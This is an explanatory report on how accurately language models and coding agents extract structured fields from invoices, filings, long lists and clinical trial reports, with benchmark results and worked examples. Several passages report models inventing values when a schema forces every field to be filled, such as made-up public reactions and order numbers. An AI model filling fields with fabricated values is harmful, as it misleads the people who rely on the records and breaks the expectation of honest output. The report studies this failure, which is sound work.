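# Reliability of language-model extraction of structured facts from documents and web pages

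## Turning text into records, and the ways a record can be wrong

Structured extraction converts free text into records with fixed fields, such as table rows, form entries or knowledge-graph links. Until recently it was mostly clerical work. People read invoices, tax forms, court filings and medical papers and typed the relevant values into a database, and engineers automated parts of the job with software built for one kind of document. Large language models, which are programs trained on text to predict what comes next, remove the need for this custom software. A user describes the record, supplies the document and gets a filled record back. The record looks the same whether or not its values are right, so anyone who relies on it needs to know how often those values are wrong, and in what way.

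### An invoice and a schema

Here is an invented invoice, shorter than most real ones:

> Harrow & Lint Ltd, Leeds. Invoice no. 2291. Issued 3 March 2026. Delivery by 17 March 2026. Four oak benches at £310 each: £1,240. VAT at 20%: £248. Total due: £1,488. Please pay within 30 days of issue.

The buyer's accounts department needs the same five facts from every invoice. It lists them in a schema, a machine-readable description of the record's fields, their types and what belongs in each.

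| Field | Type | What belongs there | Correct entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| supplier | text | company that issued the invoice | Harrow & Lint Ltd |
| invoice_number | text | supplier's number for the invoice | 2291 |
| issue_date | date, year first | day of issue | 2026-03-03 |
| total_due | number | amount payable in pounds, tax included | 1488 |
| purchase_order | text or null | buyer's own order number | null |

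The invoice has no purchase order number, so the correct entry in the last row is null, which explicitly marks a fact as missing from the source.

Most systems exchange such records as JSON, a plain-text format that puts named fields and their values between braces, and most developers write the schema in a companion language called JSON Schema. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from LlamaIndex, which sells an extraction service, defines the task as taking a document and a schema and returning structured data with evidence. This evidence, usually called grounding, is the page, passage or box on the page that supports each value.

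The model has to do four things to turn a page into a record. First, it reads the page, which may be clean digital text or a crooked scan in which a smudged 8 looks like a 3. Second, it finds the right passage, and even this tiny invoice has two dates and four amounts to choose from. Third, it copies the value or normalises it, so that "3 March 2026" becomes 2026-03-03 and "£1,488" becomes 1488. Normalising can go wrong even when the model reads the text correctly, because "3/4/2026" means 3 April in Leeds and 4 March in Chicago. Some schemas also include values that appear nowhere on the page. To fill in a payment deadline, for example, the model would have to calculate 2 April from the rule in the last line of the invoice. Fourth, it writes out the record with every brace and quotation mark in place.

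A model that accepts images can do all this in a single pass, with no visible boundary between the steps. Coding agents, which are models that write and run their own programs, can go back to the page, compute a value with a script and revise the answer before returning it, but this costs more per page.

### How the same record goes wrong

An omission is a value that the source contains but the record lacks, such as an issue_date returned as null when the date is on the page. In long documents, omissions occur in bulk, because a model can read every row it reaches correctly and still stop before the end of the table.

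Now suppose the model returns "PO-2291" for purchase_order. This is a hallucinated field, a value filled in where the source gives none. It is formatted like an order number, and its digits even appear on the page.

A total_due of 1240 is a wrong value. The model has put the price before tax, a real amount from the correct invoice, in the wrong field. Software that only searches the page for the returned value will accept it. It would also accept an issue_date of 2026-03-17, which is the delivery date.

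Misattribution is linking a correct value to evidence that does not support it. For example, a record may give the correct total, 1488, but have its grounding box around the VAT line. A clerk who checks the box finds £248 and may well replace the correct total with it. Zhang and colleagues guard against this in their scoring by counting a value as grounded only if it is correct and its box overlaps an accepted box by at least half of the area the two cover together. When a system draws on many documents, misattribution also includes crediting a true fact to a document that does not support it.

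Finally, the record can break the schema. The model might write "£1,488" as text where the schema requires a number, add an undefined field for VAT, or leave off the closing brace. This is the only one of these faults that a program can catch without looking at the invoice. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that such a program would miss, in which a source supports "country music artist" as someone's occupation but a model returns "American country music artist". The value is wrong, but the program accepts the record because it is valid JSON of the right type.

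Which fault is worst depends on how the record is used. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in a different benchmark also called *ExtractBench*, from the company Contextual AI, separate omission from hallucination because an omission loses true information while a hallucination passes false information to later steps. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) argue in *LLMStructBench*, a test on workplace emails, that a wrong value is often worse than a missing field because it can corrupt later steps unseen. Yet the point system they use to compare prompts deducts one point for a deviating text and two for a missing value. For the accounts department, a wrong total is fairly clearly worse than a missing one, because a null total stops the payment until somebody looks at the invoice, whereas a wrong total of 1240 is paid without anyone checking it.

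### Why a record needs null

If the schema had no null, the accounts department could not tell an invoice without an order number from one whose order number the model had missed. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset on cold spray, a metal-coating process, had this problem when the model dropped fields from its records. A dropped field could mean that the article never discussed the point or that the model missed it, and some of these fields had to be assumed empty. With an explicit null, the model at least gives one reading, which a person can check.

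Null also gives the model a way to leave a field blank. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this by giving thirteen models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but none of the replies' text, and asking what people thought of it. The only honest answer was that the data were missing. Each model was asked at least forty times in each of three formats: prose, a schema that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null for every field, and a schema that required every field and allowed neither.

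GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, made up a public reaction in one of forty trials when answering in prose, in none when the schema allowed null, and in all forty when the fields were compulsory. Ten of the thirteen models made up an answer every time the fields were compulsory, and the other three mostly refused to fill in the form. The nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still made up answers in 60% to 100% of trials when null was allowed. Usman deliberately used unanswerable inputs and covered only two domains, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary documents.

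A second test in the same paper used support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 picked a customer mood from the required list in all twenty trials. The field for a customer quotation was free text, which, unlike a closed list, leaves room for a disclaimer. There, the model never invented a quotation and wrote that none was available.

Some developers instruct the model to enter a value even when it cannot find one. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extraction from images, calls for hash signs in a required text field that the model cannot fill, and for the first permitted option when the field is a list. The hash signs are easy to spot later, but the first option looks like any other answer.

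### Constrained decoding

Software can now prevent almost all output that breaks the schema by using constrained decoding, which limits a model's next token to those that keep the output valid. A token is a word or a fragment of one. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. Constrained decoding excludes invalid tokens after the model computes the probabilities and before the software draws.

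Before the model starts, the software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates every valid record and nothing else. After each token, the software uses these rules to work out which tokens can come next. In simple JSON, for instance, only a quotation mark or a closing brace can follow an opening brace. The invoice schema requires all five fields, so an empty record would be invalid and only the quotation mark is allowed. The software then sets the probability of every invalid token to zero, scales up the rest so that they add to one, draws a token and repeats until the record is complete.

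Precomputing the legal tokens makes constrained decoding fast. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) does this with a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed number of states as it reads text. OpenAI uses a richer kind of grammar because a finite-state machine generally cannot track brackets nested to any depth. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that, on the company's own test of complex schemas, a model reached 93% compliance with training alone and 100% with the constraint added.

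The arithmetic shows why the guarantee stops at the form. Write p(v) for the model's original probability of token v, and Z for the sum of p over all legal tokens. The constrained probability, as *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) sets it out, is

q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is legal, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model is about to fill in the total_due field of an invoice record, and each amount is a single token. The model gives 0.50 to a pound sign, 0.30 to 1488, 0.12 to 1240 and 0.08 to other numbers. A number field can't contain a pound sign, so only the numbers remain. Their probabilities sum to 0.50, which is Z, and dividing by Z raises them to 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16. This step doesn't use the invoice, and the correct total of 1488 is still two and a half times as likely as the incorrect 1240.

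The constraint can even introduce errors. Suppose the department had declared purchase_order as plain text and forgotten to allow null. The model gives a probability of 0.95 to null and 0.05 to the quotation mark that opens a piece of text. Because the schema forbids null, the quotation mark's probability becomes 1, and the model has to write something after it. That might be "n/a", but it might also be an invented order number. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, makes every field required and tells developers to add null to a field's type wherever the value may be missing. It also warns that the model may hallucinate when it tries to fit unrelated input to the schema.

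Even the guarantee that a record will have the right form fails if the model refuses the request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit partway through the record. Also, no engine accepts every schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six engines on about ten thousand real schemas and found that the best supported twice as many as the worst.

Researchers disagree about whether the constraint makes the values themselves better or worse. Geng and colleagues measured gains of up to 4% on downstream tasks. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) raises the concern that in very small models, formatting may crowd out reasoning and leave a wrong answer in a valid schema. The wording of field names can also affect the values, because the model writes each name before its value.

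### Counting the errors

Suppose the extractor returns the correct supplier and invoice number, null for the issue date, an incorrect total of 1240, and null for the purchase order. Precision is the share of returned values that are right. Two of the three returned values are right, so precision is 2/3, or 67%. Recall is the share of expected values that the record returns correctly. The invoice contains four values and the record returns two of them correctly, so recall is 2/4, or 50%.

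Value F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), which here is 4/7, or 57%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. For example, an extractor that returned only the supplier's name would have 100% precision and 25% recall. An ordinary average would overrate it at 62.5%, while its value F1 would be 40%.

*ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), LlamaIndex's harder successor to its first benchmark, gives value F1 as 2C / (M + G), where C is the number of correct values, M the number returned and G the number expected. With the figures above, that is again 4/7. But both LlamaIndex benchmarks count null as a value, so a correct null earns credit. The record then has three correct entries out of five, and its score rises to 60%. If the model had invented an order number, the score would be 50% if nulls are not counted and 40% if they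 are. The convention matters a good deal for forms that are mostly blank. If eighty of a hundred fields are empty, an extractor that returned null for everything would score 80%.

A score also depends on what counts as a match, such as whether the supplier "Harrow & Lint" matches "Harrow & Lint Ltd". Singh and colleagues give no credit for "United States" where the expected answer is "American". Ferguson and colleagues instead set a rule for each field, with exact matching for identifiers, a small tolerance for amounts and a language model's judgement for names and free text. Real schemas usually also contain lists, such as the lines of an invoice, and the scorer must pair returned rows with expected ones before comparing them. A missing row lowers recall, and an extra or duplicated row lowers precision.

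The perfect-document rate is a stricter measure, the share of documents extracted with no wrong, missing or invented values. Invoice 2291 fails with two errors, and would also fail with one.

### From fields to whole records

Suppose an extractor gets each field right 99% of the time, and a mistake in one field doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that a record of n fields is perfect is then 0.99^n. That is about 95% for the five-field invoice, 37% for a record with 100 fields, and 2.5% for the 369-field schema that Ferguson and colleagues use for company filings. To get 99% of 100-field records perfect, the extractor would need to get about 99.99% of fields right.

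The share of documents extracted without error has to be measured, because errors need not be independent and field accuracy alone barely constrains it. With hundred-field records, 99% field accuracy could mean that every record contains one error and none is perfect, or that one record in a hundred is entirely wrong and the rest are perfect. In practice errors tend to cluster. Zhang and colleagues describe a holdings report in *ExtractBench Pro* with 3,986 fields and a note explaining that a later amendment replaces the earlier tables. An extractor that misses the note gets 308 fields wrong. Such clustering helps explain how one system averaged 96.3% value F1 on that benchmark and still extracted 59 of its 100 documents perfectly, although many of them contain hundreds or thousands of values.

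Some uses of extracted records leave very little room for such errors, and the clearest case is the verified world model. This is a formal model of a situation, used to prove that a plan or system meets a safety specification, which states precisely what must always or never happen. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a world model, a specification and a verifier that produces a guarantee, which holds relative to the model. For example, a payment program might have a proof that it never pays a supplier more than the total on record. If an extractor enters 14880 instead of 1488, the program overpays Harrow & Lint by £13,392, and the proof is still valid because it covers only the recorded total.

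## Business documents: filings, forms and long lists

Most evidence on extraction errors comes from business paperwork, including tax forms, insurance files, contracts and company filings. Nearly all the recent measurements date from 2026, and most come from companies that sell extraction. Models improved quickly during the year, and the tests used different documents, so scores from February and November shouldn't be read as a trend. In all of these measurements, extractors get a high share of individual values right but a much lower share of whole documents.

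### Valid records with wrong values

In an April 2026 study for JigsawStack, Singh and colleagues measured how often records that fit the required schema contain wrong values. They tested 21 models, including the company's own extraction model, which came sixth. Each model received a passage, a question and a schema, and had to answer with a JSON record. The passages were 5,000 Wikipedia extracts, 209 document pages and 115 meetings, all supplied as text so that models would not lose points for weak image or speech processing.

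The output of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the schema for 99.97% of the Wikipedia extracts, but only 48.6% of its records were right in every field. GLM-4.7, an open-weight Chinese model, did best on these extracts, with 52.6% of records fully correct and 83.0% of values correct. No model got more than 67.2% of values right on document pages or 23.7% on meetings.

Strict marking accounts for part of the gap. A value had to match the answer key exactly, and correct list items scored zero if they were in the wrong position. One sample record has a field for the model's reasoning, where the key is a full sentence and any other wording fails. On a measure that gives credit for overlapping words, the best score on meetings rises from 23.7% to 46.4%. The models also ran with reasoning switched off wherever the provider allowed it, and the team estimates that roughly 3% of records in the key for the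 Wikipedia extracts contain errors. So 83% probably underestimates what these models could do on short, clean text. But some of the errors are real. In one meeting, the speakers put a product's target market at 15 to 35 years, and a model returned 25 to 35.

Tenckhoff and colleagues, a university group in Berlin, had found the same gap two months earlier on much easier material. Their 995 synthetic workplace emails were a few lines long, and each schema had between five and about nine values to extract. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B tied for first with 0.96 on a field-level score that gives partial credit for near misses. Both got 0.52 on a document-level score that is close to the share of emails extracted without any error. Part of this gap again comes from the scoring, because a support ticket includes a free-text description of the problem and a paraphrase counts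 as an error.

Tenckhoff and colleagues compared giving models a schema only in the prompt with also enforcing it through constrained decoding. Summed over all the models, enforcement cut unusable outputs from 1,597 to 18 and missing keys or values from 2,879 to 1,169, but wrong or superfluous values rose from 14,171 to 20,652.

Some of that rise occurs because an email that used to yield nothing usable had no values to get wrong. But GPT-4o already returned usable JSON nearly every time, and its count of faulty emails still rose from 473 to 555. One mid-sized DeepSeek model went from 433 perfect records to 364. For those models, the constraint seems to have turned some right answers into wrong ones. Singh and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they enforced the schema for three models on the meetings: the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. The newer models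 in their test may cope better with the constraint, but three models and 115 records are too few to tell.

### Filings that no model could fill in

Neither of those tests used a large schema. Ferguson and colleagues at Contextual AI, which sells AI systems for working with company documents, used one in February 2026. Their benchmark has only 35 PDFs, but people wrote the answer key, which took 67.9 hours. They spent 56 of those hours on seven financial filings, the annual and quarterly reports that American companies send to the securities regulator. The schema for a filing has 369 fields.

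The team gave each PDF to six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, making 210 attempts. Of these, 107 (51%) produced valid output and 103 failed. All 42 attempts on the filings failed. Because the filings hold 84% of the scored fields, the models got only 4.6% of fields right across the whole benchmark, and that figure is a poor measure of how well they read.

| What happened | Cases | Likely source |
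|---|---|---|
| Model returned nothing usable | 41 | unclear; 19 of these were on filings |
| Stray comma before a closing bracket | 31 | formatting slip |
| PDF longer than 100 pages | 20 | upload limit for Anthropic's models |
| Output stopped partway | 9 | output length |
| Input too long | 2 | input length |

None of these is a misreading. In 22 cases the provider's interface rejected the document before the model could read it. A few lines of code would remove the stray commas. The 41 empty responses are harder to classify, because an empty response doesn't show why the model returned nothing.

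Misreading can be measured only in the 107 valid records, where 72.9% of fields passed. That figure comes mainly from the easier documents, since the hard ones mostly produced no valid record. It also counts a whole list as one field, so a few errors can fail a list that is largely correct. Sports results were valid in 27 of 30 attempts, but only 12.5% of their fields passed because of errors in the athletes' entries.

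Valid output fell from 51% to 37% when the team reran everything in the providers' structured-output modes, even though constrained decoding should have prevented the comma errors. The drop was mainly because each provider supports only some schema features, and all three rejected the résumé schema. Valid résumé outputs fell from 26 of 42 attempts to none, which accounts for 26 of the net 30 records lost.

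Where the interface accepted the schema, results were mixed. On research papers, with their long lists of citations, GPT-5.2 improved from 6.2% of fields to 51.0% and GPT-5 from 0% to 32.3%. On credit agreements, GPT-5 dropped from 86.9% to 70.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suspect that following the grammar competes with attention to the document. That is possible, but the drop was 22 fields across ten documents in a single run.

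The providers have since replaced all six models, and the 369-field limit no longer applies to at least some systems. By July, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, was completing bundles of American tax returns whose schemas have more than 1,300 fields. Other systems still had much lower limits. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, returned nothing for a wage statement with 152 fields.

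### Lists that stop early

Those July results come from LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench*, not Contextual AI's benchmark of the same name. Zhang and colleagues assembled 370 documents (4,869 pages) of 67 types, such as utility bills, customs forms and bankruptcy schedules. All documents of the same type share a schema, as they would in an office.

There were too many pages to label by hand, so the team used extraction systems to help build the answer key. For ordinary business documents, it ran several systems from different families and accepted any value they all agreed on. Two coding agents inspected each disagreement, and a person settled the cases the agents could not. For very long lists, the team prepared the data first and then generated a PDF from it in the style of a real filing, so it knew every answer exactly. For 169 scanned forms, up to five systems voted on each field and a person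 checked every one.

If every system misreads a value in the same way, accepting unanimous answers counts the misreading as correct, and an extractor that reads the page correctly loses a point. The scanned forms and the generated lists don't have this problem.

The systems differed mainly in how well they handled long documents. The table gives value F1 for documents of up to ten pages and for those of more than fifty, plus precision and recall for the longer group. All figures are percentages.

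| System | Value F1, short | Value F1, long | Precision, long | Recall, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 94.2 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.1 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 90.1 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 87.5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 95.7 | 78.9 | 94.0 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 77.4 | 35.8 | 71.2 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9 | 27.9 | 83.7 | 26.5 |

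LlamaExtract is LlamaIndex's own product, Reducto is a competitor, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. The last two rows show models that answer in a single call. On long documents, 84% of the values that Gemini returned were right, but it returned only about a quarter of the values it should have. On tables of more than a thousand rows, every model that answered in one call scored below 10%. One list of unclaimed property in the benchmark has 26,725 rows.

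The size of this collapse is uncertain because only 20 of the 370 documents run past fifty pages, and three of those are degraded copies of others. But high precision with low recall is what one would expect from a model that reaches a length limit, and a person who spot-checks only the returned rows would not notice the missing ones.

The overall scores also mix omissions with refusals. Gemini returned no output for 43 documents, mostly because the schema or file was too big for the interface, and each of these counted as zero. Leaving out documents with no output raises Gemini's average from 79.8% to about 90% and Claude Code's from 87.1% to about 96%. Those documents were probably harder than average, so the adjusted figures overstate both systems' performance, but a good part of the gap between products in July came from differences in which inputs they accepted.

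LlamaExtract came first with 95.6%, and Codex came second with 93.6%. LlamaIndex ran Codex at low reasoning effort and allowed it twenty minutes per document, so the order could easily have been different.

A coding agent can return to a long document and write a script to collect the rows, which should keep it from stopping early. In *LongListBench*, Fedoruk, Shchoholiev and Mehta tested this by giving Codex and Claude Code, with four different models, 32 synthetic insurance and trucking files containing 29,599 records. Their company, Kay.ai, generated the files. Field-level F1 ranged from 96.1% to 98.8%, but the agents extracted only four to seven of the 32 files with no missing, extra or altered records.

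Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, got about 1,860 records wrong, and some 1,250 of them came from three files on drivers and their motor-vehicle records. It got under 1% of the records in those files fully right, and none of the other agents exceeded 1.9%. Since agents from two companies failed on almost every record in the same files, a shared cause is more likely than four separate misreadings. The cause may be the text they worked from, which a model had transcribed from the pages beforehand. Fedoruk and colleagues warn that one heading missing from the transcript can spoil many rows. Their audit of the numbers in the transcripts found only 56 errors in 76,968, so misread digits are an unlikely cause.

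Complete extraction is hard even on the easy files, which don't have these problems. Eight of them are mileage tables with 17,565 rows in total, and three of the four agents each got 99.4% of those rows exactly right. Each of the three still got about 105 rows wrong, an average of 13 per file, and one wrong row is enough to fail a file.

### Finding the value again on the page

Extracted records may be incomplete or wrong, so a person needs to be able to check them. This requires the system to return grounding, the place in the document that each value came from. LlamaIndex's July benchmark scored grounding at two levels, the right page and the exact words. LlamaExtract had the best grounding F1 at both levels, with 84.9% for pages and 46.4% for words. Datalab, another commercial system, scored 48.5% and 2.0%.

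These scores include extraction errors, because a wrong value can't count as grounded. The word-level test is also strict because the reference box fits tightly around the words. A system that outlines the whole table cell may fail, even though a clerk could easily find the number. The 46.4% score therefore means that software can't yet automatically confirm the location of most values, not that most values came with evidence from the wrong place. If a system gives only the right page, a clerk still has to choose among several similar totals.

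The coding agents scored zero in July because nobody had asked them for evidence. Zhang and colleagues asked for it in *ExtractBench Pro*, LlamaIndex's November benchmark, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra came first with 72.2%, ahead of the best LlamaExtract setting at 66.2%. These figures cover the 81 documents that have reference boxes.

Calculated values and values on very long single-page charts were still hard to ground. When an agent calculated an answer from several places in the document, it tended to cite a printed label and leave out the inputs. On the long charts, no commercial extraction service grounded anything, and the best agent reached 27.7%.

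### Documents built to be hard

By the autumn, many systems scored above 95% on the existing benchmarks, making the systems hard to tell apart. LlamaIndex therefore built *ExtractBench Pro* from documents meant to make the best systems fail. Coding agents searched real paperwork for conventions that cause mistakes, such as definitions that change the meaning of a familiar word, or a diagram that a later page corrects. They then wrote 90 programs that each invent data and use it to produce a PDF, a schema and an answer key. The benchmark has 100 documents, with 2,622 pages and 144,141 values. As with the long lists in July, the answer key is exact because the programs generated the documents from the data.

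Zhang and colleagues ran 18 systems with a limit of three hours per document. These are six of them.

| System | Perfect documents, of 100 | Value F1 (%) | US cents per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 61 | 93.1 | 41.2 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 59 | 96.3 | 95.2 |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, Max Effort | 56 | 92.7 | 36.6 |
| Gemini CLI, Hydrogen | 46 | 80.3 | 43.9 |
| Datalab Accurate | 42 | 82.5 | 7.3 |
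| Pulse Effort | 19 | 72.1 | 10.5 |

The order of the top systems means little, because each system processed each document only once, and with 100 documents the perfect-document rate has a standard error of about five points. Settings can shift the result by more than that. In a separate comparison, Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5.5 went from 33 perfect documents to 64, above the headline figure of 61, when the team raised its reasoning effort from medium to extra high. With a limit of thirty minutes instead of three hours, Opus 5.5 would have had 51.

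The 61% figure also doesn't measure how often an extractor gets an ordinary document right, because LlamaIndex chose documents for difficulty. It ran a panel of pilot extractors on every draft and preferred documents that few or none of them could extract perfectly. When a draft proved too easy, the team made it harder. It then tested some of the same extractors on the finished set, which puts them at a disadvantage to systems that weren't in the pilot. The team acknowledges all this, and also that it didn't measure human performance.

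The benchmark's team tested whether its documents look real. Six volunteers saw pairs of pages, one from the benchmark and one from a customer's document, and tried to pick the real one. They succeeded 37.9% of the time. The team counts this as a sign of realism because guessing would give 50%, but the volunteers could also abstain, so a figure below 50% may only reflect how often they did. The volunteers also weren't experts in the paperwork.

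LlamaIndex has an interest in the outcome, as it did in July, but this time two competitors' agents finished ahead of its own product on perfect documents, which makes the ranking somewhat easier to believe.

Testing on real documents doesn't remove these problems. *RealDocBench* (Joshi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,356 questions about 581 mortgage, finance, shipping and medical documents, most of them real. Joshi and colleagues score each value separately, and also count a question as right only if all its values are. They work for Extend, which sells extraction too and whose systems are among the strongest on the test. They chose questions for difficulty and put back some on which two models had disagreed about the answer, though a person then verified every one. Each document is a single page, so the benchmark can't show whether a system stops partway through a long list. An office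 that wants to know the error rate on its own mix of paperwork has to measure it on that paperwork.

### One missed note in a list of shareholdings

*ExtractBench Pro* includes a holdings report in which a system that misses one note gets 308 of 3,986 fields wrong, even if it reads every number correctly. The report is modelled on a 13F, the quarterly list of shareholdings that large investment managers send to the American securities regulator. The file contains an original report and three later amendments, each with its own table of holdings.

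One field is the value of the manager's holding in Aveling Power S A, an invented company. The holding appears in four tables, on pages 5, 14, 23 and 32. The correct value is 164,865, from the table on page 32, rather than the 181,170 on page 5. According to a note on page 2, an amendment of the "restatement" type replaces all earlier tables in full, and the restatement box is ticked on the cover of the third amendment, on page 30.

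An extractor that misses the note and copies from page 5 produces a valid record of numbers that appear in the document. If it also returns a box for each value, a clerk who compares the values with the boxes will find that they match. Making the same mistake on the other holdings that the amendments changed accounts for the 308 wrong fields. If every other field is right and the number of fields is unchanged, value F1 is still 92.3%.

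Zhang and colleagues worked out the damage from a single oversight in several other documents.

| Document | What the extractor overlooks | Fields spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings report | the note on restatements | 308 of 3,986 (7.7%) |
| Wireline log (measurements down a well) | a second scale for high readings | 70 of 500 (14%) |
| Hotel statement | a special definition of "hosted" bookings | 27 of 168 (16%) |
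| Water audit | a list of valves opened and closed | 21 of 129 (16%) |
| Broadcast report | the cap on points for one programme | 21 of 35 (60%) |

These calculations show what would follow from each mistake, and the systems' actual outputs contain similar patterns. On a betting account, GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, got the points wrong by exactly one on 29 of 58 lines, the error that results from using decimal odds, which include the stake, instead of odds to one. On a patient record, the small model GPT-6 Luna returned 91 of 1,277 test results, with a note that it had included only the first weekly report.

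### How errors cluster

GPT-6 Astra's errors on *ExtractBench Pro* do not appear to be independent across fields. The model extracted every value correctly from 59 out of 100 documents, with 96.3% accuracy on individual values. The average document has 1,441 values, and if errors were independent, the chance of getting that many right would be around one in 10^24.

That calculation is a little unfair because the documents differ greatly in size and difficulty. The next table repeats it for each of the benchmark's six groups, using Astra's value F1 for that group as the chance of getting any one field right.

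| Group | Documents | Average values per document | Value F1 (%) | Perfect if errors were independent | Perfect in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that change how to read a table | 22 | 5,513 | 97.2 | 0% | 27% |
| Terms with special definitions | 14 | 1,089 | 99.5 | 0.4% | 64% |
| Totals with conditions attached | 12 | 34 | 89.3 | 2% | 67% |
| Diagrams of connections | 20 | 117 | 98.0 | 9% | 80% |
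| Charts and maps | 25 | 54 | 94.7 | 5% | 64% |
| Very long single pages | 7 | 501 | 99.7 | 22% | 57% |

If errors were independent, we would now expect about five perfect documents. The estimate would be somewhat higher if it accounted for differences in document size within each group, because short documents are more likely to have no errors by chance. Even then, it seems unlikely to come near 59.

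A simpler calculation needs no assumption about size. Astra's value F1, averaged over documents, is 96.3%. Since 59 documents score 100%, the other 41 must average 91%. For Opus 5.5, the 39 imperfect documents average 82%. So a typical imperfect document has something like a tenth or more of its fields wrong, rather than just one or two errors.

Different systems can also make the same mistakes. On a television advertising affidavit that only GPT-6 Astra extracted perfectly, six of the 18 systems scored 37% and another five scored 17%. The matching scores suggest a few shared misunderstandings of the rules, which a check that compares models could miss.

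Clustering makes a bad document easier to catch when someone checks the extracted records by hand. A clerk who rechecks thirty random fields of the holdings report has about a 91% chance of drawing at least one of the 308 wrong ones, but would almost always miss a single error among the 3,986 fields. However, a clerk who doesn't know about the note on page 2 and only compares each value with its box on page 5 will approve all thirty.

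## Clinical trial reports: model and human extractors compared

LlamaIndex's scores have no human baseline, but medical research provides one because reviewers routinely copy figures out of trial reports by hand. Several teams have compared reviewers' error rates with those of language models. Reviewers make many mistakes, and in the largest of these comparisons, a model with a person checking its output made slightly fewer. Models working alone range from almost perfect to wrong most of the time, depending on which facts they have to find and how their answers are scored.

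### What reviewers copy from a trial report

A systematic review gathers the studies on a question, and a meta-analysis combines their results into one estimate. Reviewers first fill in a form for each trial, recording who took part, what each group (or arm) received, how many people were in it, which outcomes the researchers measured and when, and how many people in each arm had each outcome. The form can be long. The one used in *AI-driven evidence synthesis* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) had 58 kinds of item, and ten trials produced 1,873 entries.

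Cochrane, whose methods many reviewers treat as the gold standard, requires two people to extract outcome data independently, according to the study protocol *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026). The protocol lists omissions, typing mistakes and misinterpreted results as the usual human errors in extraction.

A single wrong cell can matter because of how the results are combined. Take SELECT2, a trial of thrombectomy, which removes a clot from a brain artery, in people with large strokes. Within 90 days, 68 of 177 patients in the thrombectomy arm had died, against 71 of 171 in the arm with medical treatment alone. The risk ratio is (68/177) / (71/171), or 0.93, which slightly favours thrombectomy. The simplest kind of meta-analysis then averages the logarithms of the trials' risk ratios and weights each trial by 1/v, where

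v ≈ 1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₂.

Here a and c are the numbers of events in the two arms, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients. Trials with more events have a smaller v and so get more weight.

In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) traced how automated review systems handled a published review of thrombectomy trials. For the RESCUE-Japan LIMIT trial, a system called meta-pipe entered 58 treated patients with severe disability or death instead of the correct 36, and the error carried through into its statistics and the manuscript it generated. The risk ratio is proportional to that count, so if the other three numbers used to calculate it are right, the trial's ratio is 1.61 times too high. If the trial carried a fifth of the weight in a pooled ratio of 0.92, the error would raise the pooled ratio to about 1.01, and the apparent benefit would disappear. The extra events would also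 make the trial look more precise and increase its weight.

### A model with a checker against people alone

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two data extraction processes in six ongoing systematic reviews. In one, Anthropic's model Claude filled in the form and a person checked its entries, while in the other, people did everything. Adjudicators assessed the results without knowing which process had produced each entry. The reviews yielded 9,341 entries from 63 studies.

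| Share of entries (%) | Claude, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| Incorrect | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Major errors | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Recall | 89.4 | 86.5 |
| Precision | 99.2 | 98.9 |

Omissions were the most common error with or without Claude's help, and extracted values were nearly always right. With about 148 entries, an average study had roughly 13 errors when Claude helped and 16 when it didn't. About four errors per study were major in either case.

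The two-point advantage is less certain than the confidence intervals for incorrect entries suggest. The intervals, 8.4% to 9.6% and 10.4% to 11.7%, do not overlap, but they are as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 entries were independent. Mistakes probably cluster within studies, because entries from the same study share a layout, a writing style and an extractor. For major errors the intervals overlap, and the data show no real difference.

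Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that classifying errors required subjective judgement. The two processes disagreed on 22.8% of entries. If at least one answer had been wrong in every disagreement, the two error rates would add up to at least 22.8%, but they add up to 20%. The adjudicators must therefore have accepted both answers in some cases, perhaps because the two differed only in wording or detail.

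A person checked everything Claude produced, so these results don't show that Claude extracts as well as a person. The study had no arm in which Claude worked alone, so it can't show how many errors the model made or how many the checker removed. The reviews used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2023 and 2024 and has since replaced. The study does show that checking a model's draft was about as accurate as the conventional process and took less time. The median saving was 41 minutes per study, although the team found time hard to track consistently. A US government health research agency and the research institute RTI International paid for the work, so it doesn't have the sales interest behind many of the business benchmarks.

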